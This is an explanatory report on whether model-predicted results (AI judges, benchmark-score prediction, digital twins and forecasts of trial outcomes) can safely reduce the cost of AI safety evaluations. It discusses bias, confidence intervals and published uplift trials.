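# Can model-predicted counterfactuals safely reduce the cost of AI safety evaluation?

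## What a predicted counterfactual is and which evaluation costs it could save

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do serious harm, whether it can help a person do serious harm, or how often it behaves badly in ordinary use. Some evaluations test whether the system can complete a task, such as finding a security hole in software. In others, experts count how many of the system's answers are unsafe. A third kind, the human uplift study, measures people's performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes it as a study in which participants attempt difficult tasks with and without AI assistance. Uplift is the difference the AI makes to their performance.

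Many of these results are slow or expensive to get. A predicted counterfactual is an estimate of a result that nobody got, such as the grade an expert would have given an answer if she had read it. The evaluated system is the AI system under test, the real measurement is the slow or expensive result, and the predictor is the model or statistical method, often itself a language model, that produces the estimate. A good predictor would let an evaluator make fewer real measurements, but errors in its estimates could let a dangerous system pass as safe.

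### Where the money and time go

Expert grading is expensive because experts read slowly and charge by the hour. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) timed the expert graders in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. The team collected nine gradings per task for each system on 220 tasks, which would cost about $170,000 per system at that rate. This estimate is rough because a second review of the same task may take less time and experienced professionals charge more than the median.

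Safety evaluations run into the same expense as GDPval, which is not a safety test. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems in conversations about mental health, needed about 125,000 calls to language models, but its largest cost was 218 hours of human work. The obvious way to save money is to use an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a human expert. For machine translation, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) puts one professional pass over 10,000 passages at about $48,920 and a panel of AI judges at roughly $1,720.

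Trials with human participants cost even more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and took part in the trial, the work cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

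Long agent runs need no participants, but they use a great deal of computing. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). One pass through PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Those prices cover one attempt per task, and an agent may succeed on one attempt but fail on another. Eight attempts per task would raise the leaderboard's cost to roughly $320,000. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 even larger runs, which lasted up to eight days and each used eight high-end chips.

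Evaluators have to repeat their tests when a new version of a model comes out. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents on security flaws, gives a cost of about $5,000 for running nine models once through its 353 tasks under two agent set-ups, and treats this as a recurring expense. Developers also repeat tests many times before a release to compare half-trained versions. Time and capacity are limited too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how long a task AI agents can complete, requires about 1,000 runs per model and human review of suspicious runs. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models for lack of capacity.

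### Three kinds of missing result

A predictor can estimate the score a system would get on a test nobody ran. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. When they used a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other scores, half of the predictions fell within 3.93 points of the published figure. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave a language model a system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions. Its estimate of the system's accuracy was about as good as one based on four to eight of the system's own graded answers. Such predictions could reduce the number of agent runs and the amount of retesting for each new version.

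The missing result may instead be an expert's grade. The evaluated system has already produced its output, and an AI judge estimates the grade an expert would have given it. OpenAI trained such a judge for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another, but Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

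An uplift study cannot observe how a person with AI would have performed at the same moment without it. A trial therefore estimates the average of these missing results from a control arm, a group that does not receive the AI system. A predictor might instead estimate that average from earlier trials or from what is known about the participants. Human forecasters have tried something similar. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the results of the laboratory trial. The forecast was that 12.0% of the control arm would complete the core tasks, but 6.6% did.

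METR notes that most of the trial's costs were fixed, so using a smaller control arm to halve the number of participants would cut the total cost by less than half. Someone would still have to design the tasks, get ethical approval and run the laboratory. METR also says that the need for skilled staff, more than money, is the main obstacle to running more trials.

### Two cases and the statistics behind them

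Two invented cases show how these predictions can succeed or fail. In one, the transcript audit, a developer has 20,000 transcripts of conversations with its system and wants to know what share of them contain an unsafe answer. The true rate, unknown to the developer, is 1%, or 200 transcripts. Experts can grade 1,000 transcripts. If each took as long to review as a GDPval task, grading 1,000 would cost $86,000 and grading all 20,000 would cost $1.72 million.

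The 1,000 transcripts should be a random sample, meaning that every transcript has the same chance of selection, here one in twenty. Without random sampling, the developer might, even by accident, send the experts a set with unusually few unsafe transcripts. A random sample will contain ten unsafe transcripts on average, but one draw might contain seven and another thirteen. Variance measures this scatter between draws. It falls as the sample grows, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many gradings.

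A confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. If the experts find ten unsafe transcripts, the usual approximation gives an interval from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

Bias is error that a larger sample does not remove. Suppose an AI judge reads all 20,000 transcripts. It flags all 200 unsafe ones, but it also mistakenly flags one in fifty of the safe ones. The judge will report 596 unsafe transcripts, or about 3%. The true rate is 1%, so its bias is about two percentage points. Buying more verdicts would not reduce this bias, because the judge has already read every transcript.

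This judge classifies 98% of the transcripts correctly, but the correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only about 0.57, because two in three of its flags are false alarms. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (it can also be negative, when one rises as the other falls). High accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly every transcript is safe. A judge that passed every transcript would be right 99% of the time but miss all the unsafe ones.

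The other case is an uplift trial that randomly assigns 200 novices to two equal arms. Both arms attempt the same difficult practical task, one with an AI system and the internet, the other with the internet alone. If 40 of the 200 have used laboratory equipment before, each arm will get about 20 of them, and seldom fewer than 14 or more than 26. Random assignment also tends to balance patience, dexterity and anything else that affects success, including things nobody recorded. The arms therefore differ systematically only in their access to AI.

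Chance differences remain, and they can be large when few people succeed. In the real trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 without. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The invented trial is somewhat larger, but at similar success rates its interval for the difference between the arms would still extend about seven percentage points either way.

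### Adjusting, supplementing and replacing

The harm a bad prediction can do depends on how it is used. The most cautious use is to adjust an analysis of real data. In the uplift trial, a predictor could use each novice's education and test scores to estimate, before the trial starts, how they would do without AI (a prognostic score). All 200 novices would still take part, and analysts would use the prognostic scores to account for some of the differences between them that would otherwise look like noise. Because the novices are randomly assigned to the two arms, errors in these scores don't systematically favor either one. Useless scores would leave the trial about as precise as it would have been without them, but good ones might let the next trial recruit fewer people.

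A prediction can also supplement a smaller set of real measurements. In the audit, the AI judge reads all 20,000 transcripts and experts grade a random 1,000 of them. By comparing the two sets of verdicts on those 1,000, the developer can find that the judge's figure is about two points too high and subtract two points from the overall figure. Prediction-powered inference is a formal version of this correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) stresses that a worse judge makes the method's interval wider but not invalid. The saving is limited because experts still have to grade enough transcripts to estimate the judge's error precisely.

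Replacing the real measurement saves the most. The developer reports the judge's 3% without using the experts, or the trial recruits no control arm and compares the AI users with a predicted success rate. Drug regulators face much the same proposal when a company offers an external control, a comparison group from outside the trial. Replacing the measurement carries a different kind of risk, because nothing in the study can reveal the predictor's error. That error goes directly into the result, and the interval does not widen to reflect it because it accounts only for chance.

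Merad and colleagues tested this with a real AI judge on 568 conversations in which experts had marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The experts found a risk in about 52.5% of the conversations and the judge in about 65.5%. Over 1,000 simulated audits, intervals based on the judge alone contained the true rate far less often than they should have, while intervals that combined the judge with about 100 expert labels contained it as often as they should have.

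The laboratory trial shows the same danger in replacing a control arm with a forecast. If its organisers had used the forecast of 12.0% instead of recruiting a control arm, the 5.2% success rate among AI users would have suggested that AI more than halved a novice's chances. Overestimating the control arm's success rate is especially bad for safety because it can hide an increase caused by AI. If 12% of the AI users had succeeded, comparison with the real control arm would have shown that AI nearly doubled the success rate, but comparison with the forecast would have shown no effect.

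A predictor that was accurate on earlier systems may be less useful on more capable ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from at most 50 of its answers. Most worked well for models similar to those already measured. When the new models were more accurate than the old ones, which is usually the case safety evaluators care most about, most methods did no better than averaging over a random sample. The exception was a method that corrects its predictions against a random sample of the new model's own answers, and it kept a modest advantage.

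## Predicting an AI system's results without running the evaluation

An evaluator who wants to skip a test can try to predict the result from the system's scores on other tests, its answers to a few of the questions, or only its name. These predictions are often accurate to within a few percentage points, but they are much less accurate for systems that are stronger than earlier ones or work in a new way. Nearly all of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests of capability, such as mathematics and coding, and it is much less clear how well anyone can predict safety behaviour.

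### Filling in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, which predicts benchmark scores using only published scores. Their table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks and contains results that developers and leaderboards had reported by May 2026. Fewer than a quarter of its 11,172 cells contain a reported score, and BenchPress estimates the rest.

A model's score on a benchmark can be predicted without running it because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, two factors account for most of the differences between models. One is general capability, which raises scores on every benchmark. The other is how far a model leans towards coding and long documents rather than competition mathematics and web search. When they hid some known scores and tried to predict them, using two factors gave a smaller error than using one or three.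 Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table of scores that had no gaps, but those parts were small, and the widest covered 13 benchmarks and only six models.

BenchPress begins by stretching the scale near 0 and 100, so that a rise from 90 to 99 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 59. It then rescales the benchmarks so that they all have the same average and spread. The next step is matrix completion, a technique that recommender systems use to guess how a customer would rate a film she hasn't seen. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

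overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂)

The model's offset is how far its scores usually lie above or below the average, and the benchmark's offset is the same measure for scores on that benchmark. The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. The part in brackets combines them to represent how well the model suits the benchmark. The program looks for the u and v values that best reproduce the known scores, penalising large values to avoid fitting a handful of results too closely. It then converts the predicted score back to the original scale.

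To test BenchPress, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and used it to predict them. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10 or 11 for guessing each benchmark's average. Two runs of the same model on the same benchmark can differ by one to three points, and a change of testing software can move a score by more than five. BenchPress does well by these standards. But it predicts the scores that would be publicly reported, and many of those come from the models' developers. If developers report optimistic scores, its predictions will be optimistic too.

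The error of 3.93 points from five well-chosen benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts the five measured scores as predictions with no error and because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they tested them. They also ran a more realistic test on 27 models released during 2025. For each one, they gave BenchPress only the scores of models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores of the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

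These figures also count the revealed scores as perfect predictions, which matters a lot when a model has few published scores. The typical model in this test had 34, so revealing ten automatically made nearly a third of its errors zero. The figures are fairer for the models with the most published scores. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had more than 60, and with ten revealed, their median errors were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points.

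An evaluator also needs to know which predictions to trust. BenchPress therefore includes a small neural network that estimates how far off each prediction is likely to be. The network uses how much a dozen or so alternative predictors differ on the missing score, how many scores the model and the benchmark already have, and how closely they track their nearest neighbours in the table. From this it produces a trust score, the probability that the prediction is within a chosen number of points of the true score. The median error was 1.83 points among the most trusted fifth of predictions.

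A typical interval has to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time, which is much wider than these median errors suggest. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill. If BenchPress predicts 20%, an interval of that width reaches only to about 34%, and the developer might reasonably put off the test. If it predicts 40%, the interval includes 50%, so someone has to run the test.

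### Asking a language model that knows the system

A language model may already be able to estimate how capable a system is. Park and colleagues, whose 2025 work Zeng and Papailiopoulos discuss, asked language models to forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions, without running anything. Shan and colleagues built a related predictor for the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Entrants estimate the probability that an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. They can see up to 31 of the system's graded answers, one at a time, and half of the final score depends on predictions made after three answers or fewer.

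Before it has any of the system's answers, the predictor prompts Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to estimate what share of the questions the system will get right. The prompt contains the system's details, some sample questions, and eight examples of other systems with their measured accuracy. The predictor moves Claude's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% and then gives it the weight of four graded answers. If Claude's estimate is 80%, the starting estimate is 72.5%. If the system then gets two of its first four questions right, the estimate becomes (2 + 4 × 0.725) / (4 + 4), or about 61%. Other parts of the predictor adjust the estimate further, for instance by using other systems' answers to similar questions.

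In two sets of results, Claude's estimate was as accurate as one based on four to eight graded answers. On 277 combinations of a system and a benchmark from the competition's data, the typical error was 17 percentage points, against 20 for always guessing 50%. That matches the accuracy from four graded answers, with a 90% interval of zero to ten. On 400 newer combinations, the typical error was 13 points, against 25 for always guessing 50%, which matches eight graded answers. In simulations, the estimate's advantage had almost disappeared once the predictor had seen about seven real answers. The estimate therefore helps most when an evaluator has no other information, and she could learn as much by grading a handful of answers.

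Almost all of Claude's predictive accuracy comes from the system's name. Given only the names of two systems, it picked the one with the higher score 81.7% of the time, and the full description raised this only to 82.0%. When Shan and colleagues hid the system's identity, the estimate was barely better than guessing the same value every time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar when GPT-5.5 filled in missing scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the models' real names and 4.7 with neutral labels.

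Some of this is probably sensible inference, since a language model can predict that a large new model from a leading laboratory will beat a small old one. Some of it may be recall of published results, which would make the predictions circular. One way to check is to test the language model on systems released after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-4.1, an older model, ordered pairs of systems correctly 21 percentage points more often than ranking them by release date did, but for systems released after its cutoff it did 4 points worse than that ranking.

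Claude Opus 5.5's performance declined less on newer systems. In a public table of scores kept by Epoch AI, a research group, it ordered systems more accurately than release date did, by 8 points for systems released after its cutoff and 16 points for older ones. But the 8-point advantage came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems above those of other developers. Within either group, Claude did no better than release date. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, its advantage was only 2 points, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. Memory of published results may not explain the whole decline, because a simple statistical model without such memory also ordered newer systems less accurately. The newer systems' published scores on other benchmarks were the best predictor, ordering 83% of pairs correctly.

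This is a serious limitation for safety testing before release, when the system has no public reputation. Shan and colleagues ran a pilot on 13 cases involving systems released from June 2026 onward, the month of Claude's knowledge cutoff. The typical error was 30 points, compared with 32 for guessing 50%.

Claude was also much better at judging systems than at judging individual questions. On four of the five large benchmarks where Shan and colleagues compared the two, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. A good forecast of a system's average score does not show how the system would respond to a particular prompt, or to the same prompt with a detail changed, which is often what a safety team wants to know.

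### When the new system is stronger than the old ones

A more direct approach is to run a small part of the benchmark and predict the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The simplest method averaged the new model's scores on 50 questions and ignored the older models. Most of the others used the older models' results to learn a formula for predicting the full score from those 50 answers.

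In one experiment, the models were split at random into old and new groups, so the new ones resembled the old ones. The average of 50 random answers missed the true score by 4.8 points on average, and the best learned formula reduced this error to 2.7 points. In another experiment, the weaker half of the models served as the old ones and the strongest 30% as the new ones. There, the same formula missed by 12.8 points, while the simple average missed by 4.6.

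*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) repeated this comparison with a better predictor. The method picks questions that are informative about the overall score without duplicating one another. It also considers pairs of questions, because getting both right may be more informative than the two answers separately. The study used 30 older models and a tenth of the questions from each of seven benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The table gives the average error in percentage points for both studies.

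| Method | Zhang and colleagues: similar models | Zhang and colleagues: stronger models | Bowyer and colleagues: similar models | Bowyer and colleagues: stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Formula that did best on similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Predictions corrected with the new model's own answers | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

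In both studies, the method that did best on similar models did far worse on stronger ones than a plain average did. It also ranked the stronger models poorly. In the study by Bowyer and colleagues, it put about 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the random sample.

Asking the new model more questions did little to improve the best formula. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number from 50 to 200, the error of the random average on stronger models fell from 4.6 points to 2.0, but the best formula's error fell only from 12.8 to 11.1 because most of it was bias. The corrected method avoided this bias, but with 50 answers it still missed by 4.0 points, while a plain average of 100 answers missed by 3.1. An evaluator who can afford another 50 answers is therefore better off collecting them and taking a plain average than using the corrected method.

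The way Bowyer and colleagues choose questions explains the failure. They favour questions of medium difficulty, because those best separate the older models. A much stronger model may get all of them right, and the formula then cannot estimate how much stronger it is. They report that their predictions tend to be too low for the best models and too high for the worst.

An unfamiliar developer reduced prediction accuracy much less than an unfamiliar level of strength. When Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole family of models, such as Google's or Meta's, from the older group and then predicted that family's scores, the average error stayed at about 1.5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise found no clear loss of accuracy when they removed all the other models from the target model's developer, but BenchPress became less accurate when they removed the models whose scores most resembled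 the target's.

BenchPress's success on newly released models does not necessarily contradict these results, because a new model is not always a stronger one. The 27 models in that test included small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, which were weaker than many models already in the table. BenchPress also had several of each new model's scores on whole benchmarks, including hard ones, and these can reveal that a model is unusually strong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a different kind of method, based on how scores grow with scale, is better suited to predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

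### Reading how a system solved easy tasks

Once several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study with contributors from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether the way a model solves easy tasks can predict how well it would do on harder ones. The researchers kept only transcripts of tasks that the models had solved. A language model compared these transcripts in pairs, one from a new model and one from a model of known ability, and the researchers used the comparisons to place the new model on a scale of ability. They then checked this placement against the new model's performance on harder tasks.

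Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the scores on the easy tasks. The baseline is weak because every model had solved all of these tasks, so it predicted that each new model would be as able as the average model of the previous half-year. That prediction will be wrong whenever models are improving quickly. The method clearly beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, but the improvement in mathematics and science was not statistically significant.

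Unlike the formulas that Zhang's and Bowyer's teams tested, this method did not get worse as new models moved further beyond the strongest older one. But it failed when the type of model changed. Many of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in early 2025. When the researchers used models from late 2024 to predict how five of these would perform in mathematics, the predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, compared with a typical error of about half a unit in the main test. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge only halved the squared error.

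This failure and the one Bowyer and colleagues describe both led to underestimates of the strongest models, and in a test of dangerous capabilities an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

### From capability to safety behaviour

Little published work tries to predict scores on safety benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues used benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, summarising and coding, but none for safety behaviour. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a 2026 paper by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, *Item Response Theory for AI safety*, among efforts to cut costs by choosing the most informative tasks, but this approach still requires running part of the test.

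BenchPress's table contains one benchmark that Zeng and Papailiopoulos label as safety, the safety suite of a collection called OLMES. For each of the 132 benchmarks they could check, they found the other benchmark whose scores correlated with it most closely. The typical correlation was 0.97. The safety suite had the lowest, 0.62, and its closest match was HumanEval, a coding test with no obvious connection to safety. This evidence is thin because it concerns a single safety benchmark, and some of the high correlations for other benchmarks rest on only five models.

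There is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, though. General capability affects almost every test of what a model can do, so you can predict a lot about a model's other scores from a few of them. A model's response to a request for help with a crime also depends on choices its developer made during training. Two models could be equally good at mathematics but refuse such requests at very different rates. Without a common factor like general capability, some scores are much less useful for predicting the others.

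Tests of dangerous capabilities are a more promising case, because they too measure what a system can do. The best example so far is cybersecurity, where comparing transcripts reduced the average squared error from 1.39 to 0.26 in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. The warnings about stronger models and new types of model apply fully here, because those systems are the most likely to have a dangerous capability that earlier ones lacked.

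Even a predictor as good as BenchPress would usually be too imprecise to estimate how often a model behaves badly. In the transcript audit, the true rate of unsafe answers is 1%. A predictor with a median error of 4.6 points, which is respectable for a mathematics score, could not distinguish that from a rate several times higher. An estimate as informative as eight graded answers would be no better. A random sample of eight transcripts would contain no unsafe ones about 92% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and about 85% of the time if it were 2%.

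Developers repeat safety tests on new versions of an AI system partly to find out whether further training has changed its behaviour. A predictor that relies on earlier versions will tend to forecast that the new one behaves as they did. Suppose training has made the system more willing to help with an attack but has barely changed its mathematics and coding scores. The predictor's data would not show the change, and the evaluator would have to observe the new version's behaviour to find it.

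## Predicting what people would have done without AI

Without a control arm in Active Site's laboratory trial, an evaluator would have had to estimate how likely each of the 77 novices with AI would have been to complete the core tasks with the internet alone.

The estimate can use only facts that the AI could not have influenced, such as education, field of study and earlier laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues recorded facts like these, but of the characteristics they tested, only nonverbal reasoning (solving problems with patterns and shapes) predicted who in the control arm would succeed at growing cells, one of the three core tasks. They did not repeat the analysis for the harder tasks because so few people completed them. Only five controls completed all the core tasks, which is far too few to train a predictor of success. A predictor would also need baseline surveys from before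 the novices had access to AI, but the trial collected them in the fifth session, when half of the novices had already had access for four sessions.

Which errors matter depends on how the prediction is used. A prediction that replaces the control arm needs to be right only on average, because errors about individuals can cancel out. When a prediction is used to adjust a randomised trial, only the differences between individuals matter, so a prognostic score that is ten points too high for everyone does no harm.

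### Imitating individual people

A digital twin is a language model that uses one person's earlier answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this idea with twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article on social media.

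| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. Even random answers score 0.629. The correlation is more useful for adjusting a trial because it measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people, so using their answers as a prognostic score would reduce the number of participants a trial needs by only about 4%. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no set-up had a correlation above 0.232.

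The averages were not accurate enough to replace a control arm either. The twins' average answer missed the real one by 0.35 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from asking only 10 real people. For an outcome that 6.6% of people achieve, like the core tasks in the laboratory trial, an error of that size would be nearly nine percentage points, more than the control arm's success rate.

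On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer perfectly where the real people did not. This fault is especially worrying for a trial with novices. Many novices fail because they don't know which reagent to use, and a language model that can identify the right one may imitate them poorly. Peng and colleagues didn't test laboratory work, but if the same fault appears there, the predictions will overstate the control arm's performance and understate the uplift.

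Earlier twins seemed much more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins based on interviews that scored 0.83 on a large social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins based only on demographics. Both scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. But Peng and colleagues note that the interview study's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The interview study also measured correlation across questions for each person, and a twin can score well on that measure by agreeing with the statements most people agree with.

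A language model may add little to a simple formula that uses the same facts. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants of two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination and had official records of who got vaccinated. In the Swedish trial, the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccines. Models trained on a fifth of the participants could partly predict which of the others would get vaccinated, and adding their predictions improved precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to 1,657. Logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, used only the four attitude questions and came within three percentage points of the best model's gain. In the Ghanaian trial, vaccination depended heavily on the village, the participants' profiles did not show which villages had high rates,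 and the models could barely predict which individuals would get vaccinated.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Language models are better at predicting how an experiment will turn out on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Even with a correlation this high, a model can rank effects correctly but exaggerate all of them.

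The best evidence on predicting the size of effects comes from Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Vivalt gave language models economists' preregistered study plans, nearly all for randomised trials, and asked for forecasts of results released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On 862 effects from 21 papers, the typical error of GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

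If that accuracy carried over to the laboratory trial, the typical error would be about 1.3 percentage points, far smaller than the seven-point margin of error from chance in the hypothetical trial of 200 novices. It may not carry over, because most effects in Vivalt's sample were small, and cautious forecasts of small effects are usually close. The uplift that would alarm a safety team is large. METR's example is 15 percentage points, which is about 0.6 standard deviations at the control arm's success rate. Vivalt's average squared error came mostly from a few papers that the models forecast badly, so a small typical error doesn't show that the models would forecast a rare large effect well. The sample also leaves out studies with vague plans, which may be harder to forecast.

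Vivalt's models forecast the difference between two arms. To replace a control arm, a model has to predict the outcome in that arm itself, which can be much harder. Without any data from the vaccination trials, Batistoni and colleagues' open models missed the vaccination rate in some arms by as much as 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. Training on a pilot sample made the predicted rates much more accurate, but simply using the pilot's own rates as predictions worked about as well. The models also copied the pilot's errors. In the Swedish pilot, paying people raised vaccination by 1.6 points, and models trained only on the pilot predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. The effect among the remaining participants was 4.7 points. These models were much weaker than the ones Vivalt used, so newer ones might predict better without a pilot, though they still could not recover information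 that a small pilot doesn't contain.

A predictor that does well on an old control arm may still fail when an evaluator uses it to simulate both arms of a new trial. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a trial of climate messages and used the control group to choose between ways of prompting three small language models. The prompt that best matched individual controls made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For climate-friendly actions, as opposed to beliefs, one model's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the predicted effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

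Simulations may be more useful for choosing which trials to run. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups discussing foreign policy and correctly predicted the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons. But the original experiments came out in 2022, so their results may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

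Predicting what people would have done without a treatment is easier when there are long records of the outcome. Vivalt cites a 2026 project by Chetty and colleagues that predicts how people in job training would have fared without it. Social Finance, which works with the research group, describes matching trainees to similar people in census and tax records. These "digital twins" are not language models. Past earnings predict future earnings well. The laboratory trial admitted only people with almost no laboratory experience, so they had no comparable record of laboratory performance.

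### Forecasts that trials could check

Few uplift trials come with published forecasts to compare with their results. Two that do are METR's 2025 trial of software developers and the laboratory trial. The table also includes METR's follow-up with developers, for which METR reported no forecast.

| Trial | Sample | Forecast | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, early 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks | With AI, tasks take 24% less time (developers), 39% less (economists) or 38% less (machine-learning experts) | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
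| Developers, from August 2025: returning | 10 developers | None reported | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| Developers, from August 2025: new | 47 developers | None reported | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| Novices in a laboratory, mid-2025 | 153 novices | 12% succeed without AI, 27% with it | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it (ratio 0.79) | Ratio 0.24 to 2.62 |

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial. Developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save time and, even after finishing, believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact it had slowed them down. If METR had relied on their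 estimates instead of having them do some tasks without AI, it would have reported a substantial speed-up.

The same developers were quite good at judging which tasks were hard. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the forecasts showed that the coin flips had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this, which reduced the slowdown to 19%. The forecasts therefore improved the trial's estimate, but they would have given the wrong answer if used in place of the trial.

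In the laboratory trial, the size of the prediction error depended on who made the prediction. Parry and colleagues found that the median superforecaster expected 8% of the control arm to succeed, close to the actual 6.6%, while the median virologist expected 30%. The trial's own planners had assumed 18.8%. An evaluator choosing among these numbers beforehand might well have trusted the virologists. Some errors went in the other direction. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, but 55% of the control arm managed it.

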